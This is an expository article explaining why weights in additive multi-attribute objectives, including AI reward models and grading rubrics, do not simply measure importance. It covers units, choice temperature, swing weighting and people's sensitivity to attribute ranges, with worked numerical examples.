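# Why the weights in a learned multi-attribute objective rarely measure importance

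## Weighted objectives and the meanings of importance

A multi-attribute objective is a rule that combines several scores for an option into one number. Someone looking for a flat can rate each one on rent, size and commute and add up the ratings. Admissions committees do something similar with grades and test scores, as do companies that train AI systems with the correctness, length and tone of a model's responses. The formal theory of such rules belongs mostly to decision analysis, where Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in 1976. Statisticians fit the same formulas to data on what people rate highly or choose.

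A weighted objective multiplies each attribute's score by a weight and adds the results. Treating a larger weight as a sign that an attribute matters more, as many people do, is usually wrong or at least incomplete. "Importance" can refer to about five different quantities, and these can rank the same attributes differently.

### The additive objective

The simplest and most common form is a weighted sum:

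U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is an option, x₁ to xₙ are its scores on n attributes, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. An attribute is any property that someone can score, such as the length of a response. Its weight is how much the total changes when its score goes up by one unit.

Suppose a researcher has fitted the following objective to people's judgements of AI responses:

U = 0.4 × correctness − 0.002 × length + 1.0 × politeness

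Correctness runs from 0 to 10 points, length is a count of words, and politeness runs from 0 to 1. A response with 8 points for correctness, 300 words and a politeness of 0.5 scores 3.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.1. A second response with 7 points for correctness, 150 words and a politeness of 0.9 scores 2.8 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.4, so it ranks higher despite being less correct.

The sum allows that kind of compensation because a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on any other, at a rate that never changes. Real preferences may not work this way. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) gives the two conditions that justify the additive form. The first, mutual preferential independence, requires that a person's preferences over any subset of the attributes stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. The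 second, difference independence, requires that the gap in preference between two levels of an attribute also stay the same whatever the levels of the others. If a reader values a polite tone in a correct answer but finds it irritating in a wrong one, the second condition fails, and no single weight for politeness can be right.

Before summing, decision analysts usually convert each raw score into a value between 0 (the worst level under consideration) and 1 (the best), then apply the weights to those values. The example above applies the weights directly to the raw scores, as much applied work does.

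### Where the weights come from

Designers often set the weights themselves. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, scores an agent's behaviour on several dimensions and gives each a fixed weight between 0 and 3. The developers chose these weights through an ablation study, in which they changed parts of the method and compared the results.

A more careful designer can derive the weights from a person's answers to structured questions. In the Tradeoff procedure, which Sun and colleagues describe, a flat-hunter might compare two imaginary flats. One has the best commute on the list and the highest rent. The other has the worst commute, and the flat-hunter lowers its rent until the two flats seem equally good. If the reduced rent is then 0.6 of the way from worst to best in value, the weight on commute is 0.6 times the weight on rent. If the weights sum to one, rent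 gets 0.625 and commute 0.375.

The other route is to fit the weights to data, such as ratings. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies Tripadvisor hotel reviews in which guests give an overall score of one to five stars and also rate six aspects: value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. A linear regression on such reviews (the 2019 set alone has 332,349) finds the six weights that predict the overall score with the smallest squared error. The same method works for academic peer review, where reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving it an overall score.

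Many datasets contain no ratings, only choices between two options. The standard tool for these is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = U(A) − U(B)

When U is a weighted sum, D is a weighted sum too:

D = w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + w₂(x₂ᴬ − x₂ᴮ) + … + wₙ(xₙᴬ − xₙᴮ)

So fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on attribute differences. In the example above, let A be the second response. A is one point lower on correctness, 150 words shorter and 0.4 higher on politeness, so D = −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.3 and the probability of choosing A is about 57%. Fitting works in the opposite direction, starting from many recorded choices and searching for the weights that would have made those choices most probable.

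The chooser can be an AI model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) presents a model with pairs of options that differ on five attributes and fits a logistic regression to its choice probabilities. The regression uses probabilities instead of only the winning options because a trial in which the model puts 98% on one option carries more information about its preferences than one in which it puts 52%. Two steps affect what the weights mean. The paper divides each attribute difference by the attribute's full range before fitting, then rescales the fitted weights so that the largest has size 100. Neither step appears in the plain formula, and a reader who sees only the final weights couldn't know about them.

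*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses fitted weights to set what an agent will learn to pursue, not only to describe past choices. The options are imagined trajectories, which are summaries of what an agent might do in one episode of a task, with each feature drawn at random from its allowed range. In some experiments, a language model reads a written specification and picks the better trajectory of each pair by majority over three queries. When preferences are noisy, the researchers fit one linear model to the collected pairs and use its coefficients as the reward weights.

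### Reward models and rubrics

A reward model scores AI responses so that developers can use the scores to train or select other models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives that compress complicated human preferences into a signal that training can use. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways to build one. The first uses pairs of responses, with one marked by people as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains the model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The second uses ratings on separate attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and trains the model to reproduce all of them with the smallest squared error. This produces one score for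 each attribute, and somebody still has to combine them. One version of the paper's system takes the plain average, which gives every attribute the same weight.

A reward model of the first kind is normally a large neural network that contains no list of attribute weights. The additive objective is either an idealisation or a simpler formula that a researcher fits to the network's scores afterwards.

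The weights are explicit in a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for judging a response to a particular prompt. Each criterion is an attribute, usually with only two possible scores. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which a judge (typically another language model) decides whether the response satisfies each criterion, and the reward is the points for the satisfied criteria divided by the points available. With three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that satisfies the first and third gets 0.7. A response that satisfies only the first gets 0.5, and so does one that satisfies only the second and third, even though the two may read very differently.

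### The importance reading in current work

Researchers who build these systems routinely describe the weights as importance. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues imagine an ideal list of quality dimensions behind every human judgement, including factual accuracy, politeness and length. Each dimension has a weight that "captures the importance of that dimension" in the comparison at hand, and a Bradley-Terry reward model should ideally approximate the weighted sum. They allow the weights to change between comparisons, and write that accuracy should far outweigh politeness in a question about facts. A single set of weights fitted to a whole dataset cannot change in this way.

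In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) look for rubric weights "reflecting the relative importance of the criteria". They object to equal weights. In one of their cases, a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and the rubric counts each of these as much as the right answer. They instead ask a language model which of two criteria is more important, repeat this for every pair, and compute the weights from the answers. Their goal, however, is for the weighted score to rank responses the way people do, which is a separate requirement. The importance a model assigns to a criterion may match the multiplier that best reproduces human rankings, but the additive formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

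*MetaRubric* (2026) also describes weights as importance: each criterion "carries an importance weight". In *RUBAS*, a coefficient "controls the importance" of a criterion within its dimension. The developers give larger coefficients to high-impact behaviours, such as calling the correct tool, so that these dominate the dimension's score. But if nearly every attempt by the agent calls the correct tool, that criterion adds the same amount to nearly every score, and the differences between those scores come from other criteria, however large the coefficient.

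Kitch and Shah note that researchers who fit a linear model commonly take the criterion with the largest coefficient to be the one that counts most in the evaluators' decisions. They prove that this can fail badly when the true rule is not a weighted sum and some combinations of scores are more common in the data than others. For example, suppose an evaluator approves an item only if it passes both of two criteria, so the criteria are equally important. Forty items pass both, forty pass only the second, and ten pass only the first. Least squares without a constant term gives the first criterion a weight of 0.67 and the second a weight of 0.17. The second gets a smaller weight because four times as many items passed only that criterion and were rejected as passed only the first.

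The proof also covers reversals, in which the criterion that counts for more gets the smaller weight. Kitch and Shah apply it to an earlier study of how expert evaluators weigh novelty against feasibility. That study concluded from its coefficients that evaluators with expertise in only one of the relevant fields overweighed novelty more than those with expertise in both. Kitch and Shah show that the opposite could be true, but they give no evidence that the study was wrong.

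### Five meanings of importance

Market researchers encountered this ambiguity decades ago, because they wanted to know which features of a product to improve. According to Boating Industry's *The Meaning of "Importance"*, James Myers and Mark Alpert observed in 1968 that an "important" feature could be one that buyers desire or one that affects what they buy. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) reviewed the ten most common methods of measuring attribute importance in the behavioural sciences and found a lack of validity among them. Much of this problem disappeared once they sorted the methods by the dimension of importance each one measures, because methods that measure the same dimension tended to agree. In decision analysis, *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making* (1999) argues that weights have different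 interpretations under different aggregation rules, and that many decision makers and researchers have misunderstood or neglected this.

For weighted objectives, five meanings need separate names.

| Meaning | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off rate | How much of one attribute compensates for losing one unit of another? | The two weights, together with the units of both attributes |
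| Swing | How far does the total move when the attribute goes from its worst to its best level in a given set of options? | The weight and those two levels |
| Influence | How far do differences in the attribute account for differences in the total across a given set of options? | The weights and the scores of all the options in the set |
| Causal effect | How much does the score change when someone alters this attribute and holds the rest fixed? | An experiment on whoever, or whatever, gives the score |
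| Stated priority | How much does a person or model say the attribute matters? | Asking |

The trade-off rate is the meaning closest to the formula. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls it a value trade-off, meaning how much an option must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. Many decision analysts mean swing when they speak of the most important attribute. In the procedure that Sun and colleagues describe, a person ranks imaginary options, each with one attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. The most important attribute is the one at its best in the top-ranked option. Given a different list of flats, with a narrower spread of rents, the same person with the same tastes could rank a different attribute first.

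In air travel, an attribute's stated priority can differ greatly from its influence on choices. Passengers asked what matters in an airline will put safety at or near the top. Yet Forrester's *A Crisis In The Air* reports that only 25% of flyers had made a travel decision based on safety, and attributes this to their considering most airlines safe. Safety has little influence despite its high stated priority because an attribute on which the options hardly differ cannot do much to separate them. Its trade-off rate may still be enormous, since few people would accept a real chance of a crash in return for a cheaper ticket.

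In rubrics, too, a criterion's swing can differ from its influence. A pass-fail criterion worth 10 points has a swing of 10 points as long as at least one response passes and at least one fails, but its influence depends on how the passes and fails are distributed across the responses. Yazdani and colleagues make a similar distinction, explaining that the assigned points express how much a criterion should count, but not how strongly the verdict on it distinguishes the responses a model is currently producing.

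Causal effect is the meaning most easily confused with the weight. Within the formula they are the same, because raising the politeness score alone by one unit adds exactly 1.0 to the total in the example. But the formula is only a model of whoever made the judgements. Wang and colleagues warn that if a large share of the preferred responses in a dataset have a polite tone, a Bradley-Terry reward model may reward politeness everywhere, even in comparisons where it didn't affect the choice. The people who made those choices might not care at all if a response were politer but otherwise unchanged.

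The fitted objective for AI responses adds 0.4 per point of correctness, subtracts 0.002 per word and adds 1.0 per point of politeness. These weights alone don't show which attribute matters most, because they don't show how much the responses vary in length or tone, or what the people who judged them would have said they cared about. Ranking the attributes by the size of their weights would simply put politeness first, correctness second and length far behind.

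## Units, overall scale and what choices can reveal

In the fitted objective for AI responses, the weight on length looks tiny next to the weight on correctness largely because the researcher measured length in words. One word is a very small part of a response, while one point is a tenth of the correctness scale.

### Changing the unit

Suppose an attribute has scores x and weight w, and let c be any positive number. Multiply all the scores by c, divide the weight by c, and the attribute's contribution to the total becomes

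(w / c) × (c × x) = w × x

This is the same contribution as before, and the other terms haven't changed, so every option keeps its total and every pair keeps its difference D. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts the same probability for each choice. The recorded choices also give no reason to prefer either unit, because each weight in the old unit has exactly one counterpart in the new unit that makes those choices equally probable.

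Measuring length in hundreds of words (c = 0.01) changes the size of its weight from 0.002 to 0.2. In thousands of words the size is 2.0, which is larger than the 1.0 on politeness and the 0.4 on correctness. Scoring correctness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10 then raises its weight to 4.0, making it the largest. By changing units, a researcher can produce any ranking of the three attributes without changing any predictions.

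Transport economists meet the same thing when they fit weights to people's choices of route. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives the example of recording travel time in hours instead of minutes, which multiplies its coefficient by 60 and leaves the model as it was. Hess's test for whether two formulas are the same model is, roughly, whether they imply the same change in the total for the same physical change in each attribute. By that test, −0.002 per word and −0.2 per hundred words are one weight written in two ways. The "per word" belongs to the weight just as "per hour" belongs to a speed, and the number means nothing without it. (All this assumes a plain fit, since a penalty on large weights would treat 0.2 and 0.002 differently.)

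The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding 5 to every correctness score raises every total by 2 and leaves the differences between totals unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that for this reason a Bradley-Terry fit determines scores only up to a constant. A score of zero from a reward model trained on choices therefore doesn't mark a boundary between good and bad responses.

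### Changing the scale and keeping the weight

Changing an attribute's units without adjusting its weight can change which response wins. Suppose two responses are equally polite, but response A has 9 points for correctness and 850 words, while response B has 7 points and 250 words. Leaving out politeness, A scores 3.6 − 1.7 = 1.9 and B scores 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, so B wins. If someone then records length in hundreds of words but leaves the weight at 0.002, A loses only 0.017 for its length and B loses 0.005, so A wins by 3.583 to 2.795. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the listed weights are the same, but a response would now have to be 20,000 words longer to cancel out one point of correctness.

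People who think of weights as priorities can easily make this mistake, since a priority shouldn't depend on how a database stores word counts. A rubric designer could make it by replacing a pass-fail score of 0 or 1 with a mark from 0 to 5 while keeping the criterion's multiplier at 3. The most the criterion can add to the total then rises from 3 to 15.

*Uses and Misuses of Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) in Environmental Decision Making* (Steele, Carmel and colleagues, 2009) warns that when a weighted average uses fixed criteria weights, the final ranking depends on the scales chosen for scoring the options. The warning covers the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare criteria in pairs and a formula turns their answers into weights. A blog summary of the article, *Uses and Misuses of Multi-Criteria Decision Matrix (MCDA) in Environmental Decision-Making*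 (2012), quotes its statement that criteria weights, "taken on their own, are meaningless", and explains that the method obscures the relationship between weights and scales. Someone can answer that water quality is twice as important as cost without being told what one unit of either will be.

Analysts often test a ranking by varying the weights slightly to see whether the winner changes. This test can miss a mismatch between the weights and the scales, because it keeps the scales fixed. Steele and colleagues recommend that analysts set the weights and scales together.

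### The scale of the whole objective

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of options intact. It does change the predicted choices, however. In the earlier example D was 0.3 and the probability of choosing the shorter, politer response was 57%. Doubling every weight makes D = 0.6 and the probability 65%. So the overall size of the weights describes how predictable the choices are, and a second quantity describes the same thing. This is the temperature τ, which measures the randomness of choice:

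P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/τ))

When the temperature τ is small, the chooser nearly always picks the option with the higher total, and when τ is very large, the choices approach coin flips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this formula to simulate raters of varying reliability. Doubling τ has the same effect as halving every difference in score, so a simulated rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at τ = 1 does so only 75% of the time at τ = 2.

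The usual Bradley-Terry formula has no τ because it sets τ to one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that turn a more general model of uncertain scores into the Bradley-Terry model. Setting τ to one is a convention that choice data can't confirm. When D is a weighted sum, D/τ is the same sum with each weight divided by τ, so choices reveal only w/τ. Doubling both the weights and τ would leave the probability of every choice unchanged.

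Suppose two raters judge responses on correctness and clarity, both marked out of 10, and a separate fit for each rater gives these coefficients:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Relative weights | τ, if weights sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Second rater | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.67 |

In the model, the two raters have the same relative weights and differ only in how consistently they choose the response that is better overall. Each would be equally likely to choose a response that is one point more correct or another that is two points clearer. If one response leads by one point on both attributes, the first rater picks it 95% of the time and the second 65%. The fivefold difference in their correctness weights therefore doesn't mean that correctness matters five times as much to the first rater.

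A rater with a high τ isn't necessarily inconsistent or careless. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that all of a person's coefficients are small when factors outside the model drive their choices. The second rater might be applying a strict, stable standard of humour that nobody recorded. Hess and Train also show that data from many people can't isolate this effect. For example, buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing. They may like both, or unrecorded factors may affect them less, and the correlation between the two coefficients combines all such causes.

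### Separating the weights from the temperature

To get w from w/τ, a researcher has to add an assumption about size. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for personalising AI models. The method starts with a set of expert models, each trained to score well on one attribute, such as one aspect of story quality. A user compares pairs of outputs, the method estimates the user's weights from those choices, and the weights determine how much of each expert goes into a merged model.

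Two conditions together separate w from τ. The first is that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The fitted coefficients, which are w/τ, must then sum to 1/τ, so dividing each by their sum gives the weights. The table gets 2/3 and 1/3 from both pairs of coefficients this way. An objective that penalizes length satisfies this condition only if the attribute is scored as brevity instead.

The second condition is that the comparisons vary in every direction of attribute space. Suppose that in every pair, the more correct response is exactly 100 words longer for each extra point of correctness. With weights of 0.4 per point and −0.002 per word, each extra point is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The same choices are predicted by a weight of 0.2 on correctness and none on length, or by a weight of zero on correctness and +0.002 on length, which describes a rater who just likes long answers. More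 pairs like these wouldn't help, because correctness and length would still differ in the same proportion.

With many attributes, a small dataset always leaves some directions untested. Shen and colleagues use 29 attributes for summaries of radiology reports. Because the weights must sum to one, they can vary in 28 directions, and ten comparisons can inform at most ten of them. In the other directions, the estimate rests on the prior, the starting assumption about the weights, which in this method is centered on equal weights. In simulations, the 90% uncertainty intervals for w/τ contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But intervals from the prior alone had similar widths and were about as accurate, so the choices had added little information about individual weights.

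The weights were still useful. After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the personalised model to an equal mix of experts in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. When the researchers fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, without a prior, the weights varied more between samples of 100 comparisons, yet the simulated users preferred the resulting outputs on all three tasks. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered a user's weights.

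*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) examines what happens when the assumed size of the weights is wrong. It studies two-player games, where an observer can't tell a careful player with little at stake from an erratic player with a lot at stake. The paper fixes the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squared weights) instead of the sum of the weights. If the assumed length is ten times too large, the estimated temperature is also ten times too large, but the weights keep their proportions. In a simulated game with eight features, the error in those proportions stayed low for assumed lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

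Virk and colleagues call these proportions "the relative importance of features", but the proportions depend on the units. If someone marks correctness out of 100 instead of 10, the first rater's coefficients become 0.2 and 1, and the relative weights become 1/6 for correctness and 5/6 for clarity, though the rater hasn't changed. Shen and colleagues avoid raw units by dividing each attribute by its standard deviation in a separate sample. Other researchers divide by the attribute's range. Both are still choices of unit, and they give different shares.

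### Attention and habit

So far τ has been the same for every comparison a rater makes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and writes

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which equals D in the standard Bradley-Terry formula. "Value" means the judgement a rater would reach after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much of the difference affects the choice in a particular comparison, and the default covers habits such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format.

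A log-odds of 0.3 for choosing A over B could come from A being better by 0.3 with attention of 1, or better by 3 with attention of 0.1. B could even be better by 0.7, with attention of 1 and a default, such as a habit, adding 1.0 in A's favour. Xing proves that for any proposed values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Even if defaults are ruled out, attention that varies from pair to pair can explain the choices under any values that agree with the majority about which option in each pair is better. More choices of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because they only measure the same probabilities more precisely.

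If attention is equal everywhere and there are no defaults, it acts like 1/τ and only rescales the values. Uneven attention can change the ranking. In Xing's example, three responses have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A might beat B about 60 times and C about 60 times, while B might beat C about 88 times because that difference is easy to see. The majority chooses the better response in every pair. But when every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first, with 128 wins to A's 120.

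The same reasoning applies to attributes. If raters notice length at a glance but catch only some factual errors, the coefficient on correctness shrinks relative to the coefficient on length, even if the raters care about errors just as much as before. A coefficient can also reflect a habit rather than something the raters value. Xing points out that Bradley-Terry scores can accommodate a systematic preference for concise answers, so the −0.002 per word might describe a reflex that the raters would reject if they thought about it.

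There is some evidence that real votes don't fit a single score for each AI model, though the cause is unclear. If each model had a single score, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C would equal those of A over C. Xing checked this using 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the responses of two AI models. Patterns that no set of single scores could produce made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, slightly more than the average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). As Xing notes, pooling different voters and prompts can create such patterns without any lapse of attention.

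### Ratios of weights

Dividing one weight by another removes the temperature, because (w₁/τ) / (w₂/τ) = w₁/w₂. This ratio is the trade-off rate. In the example, it is 0.4 / 0.002 = 200, so one point of correctness compensates for 200 extra words. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the ratio becomes 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, which describes the same trade because two hundreds of words are 200 words.

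Some researchers estimate the ratios directly. Hess explains that they can fix one attribute's weight and estimate the scale, which reflects how random choices are, instead of fixing the scale and estimating every weight. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, the weights in the example are −0.005 for each word and 2.5 for politeness, so raising politeness from 0 to 1 is worth 2.5 points of correctness. Transport economists usually fix the weight on cost, which turns the other weights into amounts of money.

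If a traveller's weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per pound, an hour saved is worth £12. If choices become twice as random, both weights halve and the hour is still worth £12. If a rise in income halves only the weight on cost, the trade-off itself changes and the hour is worth £24. This calculation requires time and cost to enter the formula as plain weighted terms. If a weight depends on income or on another attribute, the trade-off rate varies too, and the researcher has to calculate it for each case. The traveller's attention also affects the ratio of the weights unless it is equal across attributes.

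When the units are fixed and the model fits, choices reveal trade-off rates between attributes. These rates don't rank the attributes by importance, because a point of correctness and a word of length are different kinds of thing. Similarly, an exchange rate of 200 yen to the pound doesn't show that Britain has a larger economy than Japan.

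## Attribute ranges and the debate over swing weights

Points of correctness and words of length both change the same total, so their swings (how much each can change it within a given set of options) can be compared even though their units can't. The swings depend on the set of options but not on the units.

### From raw weights to swings

Min-max scaling replaces an attribute's raw score with its position between the worst and best levels in the set:

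v = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

The worst level becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. For length, where shorter is better, the worst level is the longest response in the set. Rearranging the formula gives x = worst + (best − worst) × v, so the attribute's contribution to the total is

w × x = w × worst + w × (best − worst) × v

The term w × worst is the same for every option and cancels in any comparison. That leaves w × (best − worst) as the weight on v. This is the raw weight times the range, or exactly the attribute's swing. (Length has a negative weight and a negative difference between best and worst, so its swing comes out positive.)

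Suppose an AI model has written a pool of responses to one prompt. Their correctness scores range from 6 to 9, their lengths from 50 to 850 words, and their politeness scores from 0.8 to 1.0. The fitted objective is the same as before.

| | Raw weight | Levels in the pool, worst to best | Swing | Share of all swings | Share if correctness runs from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.4 per point | 6 to 9 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
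| Length | −0.002 per word | 850 to 50 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Politeness | 1.0 per unit | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Politeness has the largest raw weight, followed by correctness and then length. The swing weights reverse this order, yet both sets of weights describe the same objective. A response with a correctness of 8 points, a length of 250 words and a politeness of 0.9 scores 3.2 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 3.6 with the raw weights and 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.1 with the swing weights on the min-max scales. The difference of 1.5 is the raw score of a response with the worst level of every attribute, and it is the same for every response in the pool.

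Adding two responses to the pool, one with 0 points for correctness and one with 10, raises the swing of correctness to 4.0 and its share to 0.69, well ahead of length. Nobody's preferences have changed, and a point of correctness still compensates for 200 words. Because the shares must add up to one, the share of politeness halves even though its scores and weight stay the same. A single response with 0 points would have been enough to put correctness first, with a swing of 3.6. Min-max scaling uses only the two most extreme levels of each attribute, so one unusual response can change the order of the attributes. Dividing by the standard deviation instead makes the result less dependent on a single response. If every response is equally polite, politeness has no swing and the formula divides by zero.

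Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the general rule for updating a share. If an attribute had a share of w and its range grows by a factor T, its new share should be

T × w / (T × w + 1 − w)

For correctness, T is 10/3 and w is 0.40, which gives 1.33 / 1.93 = 0.69. This form of the rule assumes that every point on the scale has the same value. If points differ in value, T is the factor by which the value of the whole range grows.

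Researchers who divide each attribute by its range before fitting, as in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, get swings straight from the regression.

### Asking people for swings

A designer with no data to fit can ask people about swings instead. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, quote the question that Keeney and Raiffa put at the centre of this in 1976. A person imagines an option with everything at its worst, then considers improving some attributes "from the worst to the best position" and says which they would rather improve. For the pool of responses, swing weighting goes like this:

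1. Imagine a response with 6 points for correctness, 850 words and a politeness of 0.8.
2. Choose one attribute to raise to its best level. Someone whose preferences match the fitted objective would cut the length to 50 words, because this adds 1.6 to the total. That swing gets 100 points.
3. Choose the attribute to raise next, and continue until all of them have a rank. Here correctness comes next and politeness last.
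4. Rate each remaining swing against the 100. Raising correctness from 6 to 9 adds 1.2, which is three quarters of 1.6, so it gets 75. Politeness gets 12.5.
5. Divide each number by their sum, 187.5. The weights are 0.53 for length, 0.40 for correctness and 0.07 for politeness, the same as the shares in the table.

In *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, Troffaes and Sahlin (2017) tie the 75 in step 4 to a choice between gambles. A person who gives correctness 75 should be indifferent between two offers. The first is certain to give the response with only its correctness raised. The second gives a 75% chance of the response with only its length cut and a 25% chance of the response with everything at its worst. Troffaes and Sahlin also let people answer with a range, such as a chance between 20% and 30%.

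Troffaes and Sahlin mention a common criticism that all the method's comparisons involve extremes. In their example, about removing an invasive species from a body of water, they instead compare options that fall one step short of the best on a single attribute. Ecologists can picture these more easily than a case in which almost everything has gone wrong.

Decision analysts object to the simpler approach of asking people how important each attribute is, because that question has no definite answer. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, imagines a job-hunter who says that salary is the most important goal, but who wouldn't take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. The job-hunter is being consistent, because the statement about salary doesn't include an amount.

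The missing amount matters as soon as someone uses the answer as a weight. Suppose a person says that correctness is twice as important as length. If the analyst applies this to the ranges in the original pool, one point of correctness offsets 533 words. If correctness instead runs from 0 to 10, one point offsets 160 words, and the person may not have meant either figure.

In 1977 Ward Edwards published SMART, one of the best-known methods based on direct ratings, but he later agreed with this criticism. Parnell and Trainor quote a 1994 paper in which Edwards and Hutton Barron call the method "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignores the spread of each attribute. Parnell and Trainor also report that their students say they understand swing weights but go back to rating importance when they weight attributes they think they know well.

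### How far people adjust to ranges

Swing weighting gives the right weights only if people adjust their answers when the ranges change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people do this when giving SMART ratings. They asked 24 psychology students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. The students, who were told to take the ranges into account, gave 10 points to the least important attribute and multiples of 10 to the others. The researchers then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute and asked for new weights. For example, they changed the highest number of break-ins per year near an apartment from 20 to 15, or from 15 to 20.

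Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 gave 40 new weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 did not change. Only one of the 40 was correct. This is close to what guessing would produce, but most of the required changes were small, and ordinary inconsistency between answers could have hidden them. The errors also had little effect on decisions, since the best option differed from the one under correct weights in just 3 of the 40 cases.

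A second experiment used a much simpler problem and a larger change. The researchers told 69 students about three cars with mileages of 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, and said that mileage was twice as important as the car's weight, so the two attributes had weights of 2/3 and 1/3. They then doubled all the mileages. By the formula, the weight on mileage should rise to 0.8. Of the 34 students who had to say whether the weights should change, 24 said they shouldn't and 5 gave exactly the right answer. The researchers told the other 35 that a change was necessary. Twice as many of these students moved the weights in the wrong direction as in the right one, though the researchers suspect that the wording confused people.

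The expected answer of 0.8 depends on an extra mile per gallon being worth the same at every level. For a driver who cares about fuel bills, it is worth less at higher mileage. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves 3.3, so this driver's weight on mileage should have fallen. Some of the answers counted as wrong may therefore have been sensible, but leaving the weights unchanged, as most of the first group did, doesn't fit either view.

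Later studies measured how much of the required adjustment people make. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects their results using a range sensitivity index. The index is based on the ratio w / (1 − w), which compares an attribute's share of the total weight, w, with the combined share of the others. It equals the actual change in this ratio divided by the change the theory requires. In the car problem, the ratio should rise from 2 to 4, so a student who answered 0.75 would have raised it to 3 and would score 0.5. A person who ignores the range scores 0, and one who adjusts fully scores 1.

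Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared a regression procedure with direct ratio judgements, in which people say how many times as important one attribute is as another. People adjusted their weights too little for the attribute ranges under both methods, but the shortfall was smaller with regression.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods of eliciting weights in two experiments. One of the problems, described in Baron (2000), *Measuring value tradeoffs*, was a choice of job in which the starting salary ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 and the holiday allowance ranged either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Doubling the range of holidays should double the weight of holidays relative to salary. This relative weight didn't rise when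 people rated importance directly. It rose when they compared the two swings, for instance by judging the difference between 5 and 25 days to be a fifth of the difference in salary, and when they used the trade-off method, lowering the top salary until the two ranges seemed equally valuable.

| Study | Method | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Von Nitzsch and Weber | Direct ratio and regression | 0.17 to 0.75, mean 0.34 |
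| Fischer | Direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Fischer | Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Fischer | Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

In the running example, the share of correctness should rise from 0.40 to 0.69 when its range widens to the full 10 points. It would reach only 0.46 with an index of 0.12, and 0.62 with an index of 0.62, so the question chosen makes a large difference to the result. Fischer's explanation, which Monat quotes, is that people respond more to ranges the more the task makes them compare differences in value across attributes.

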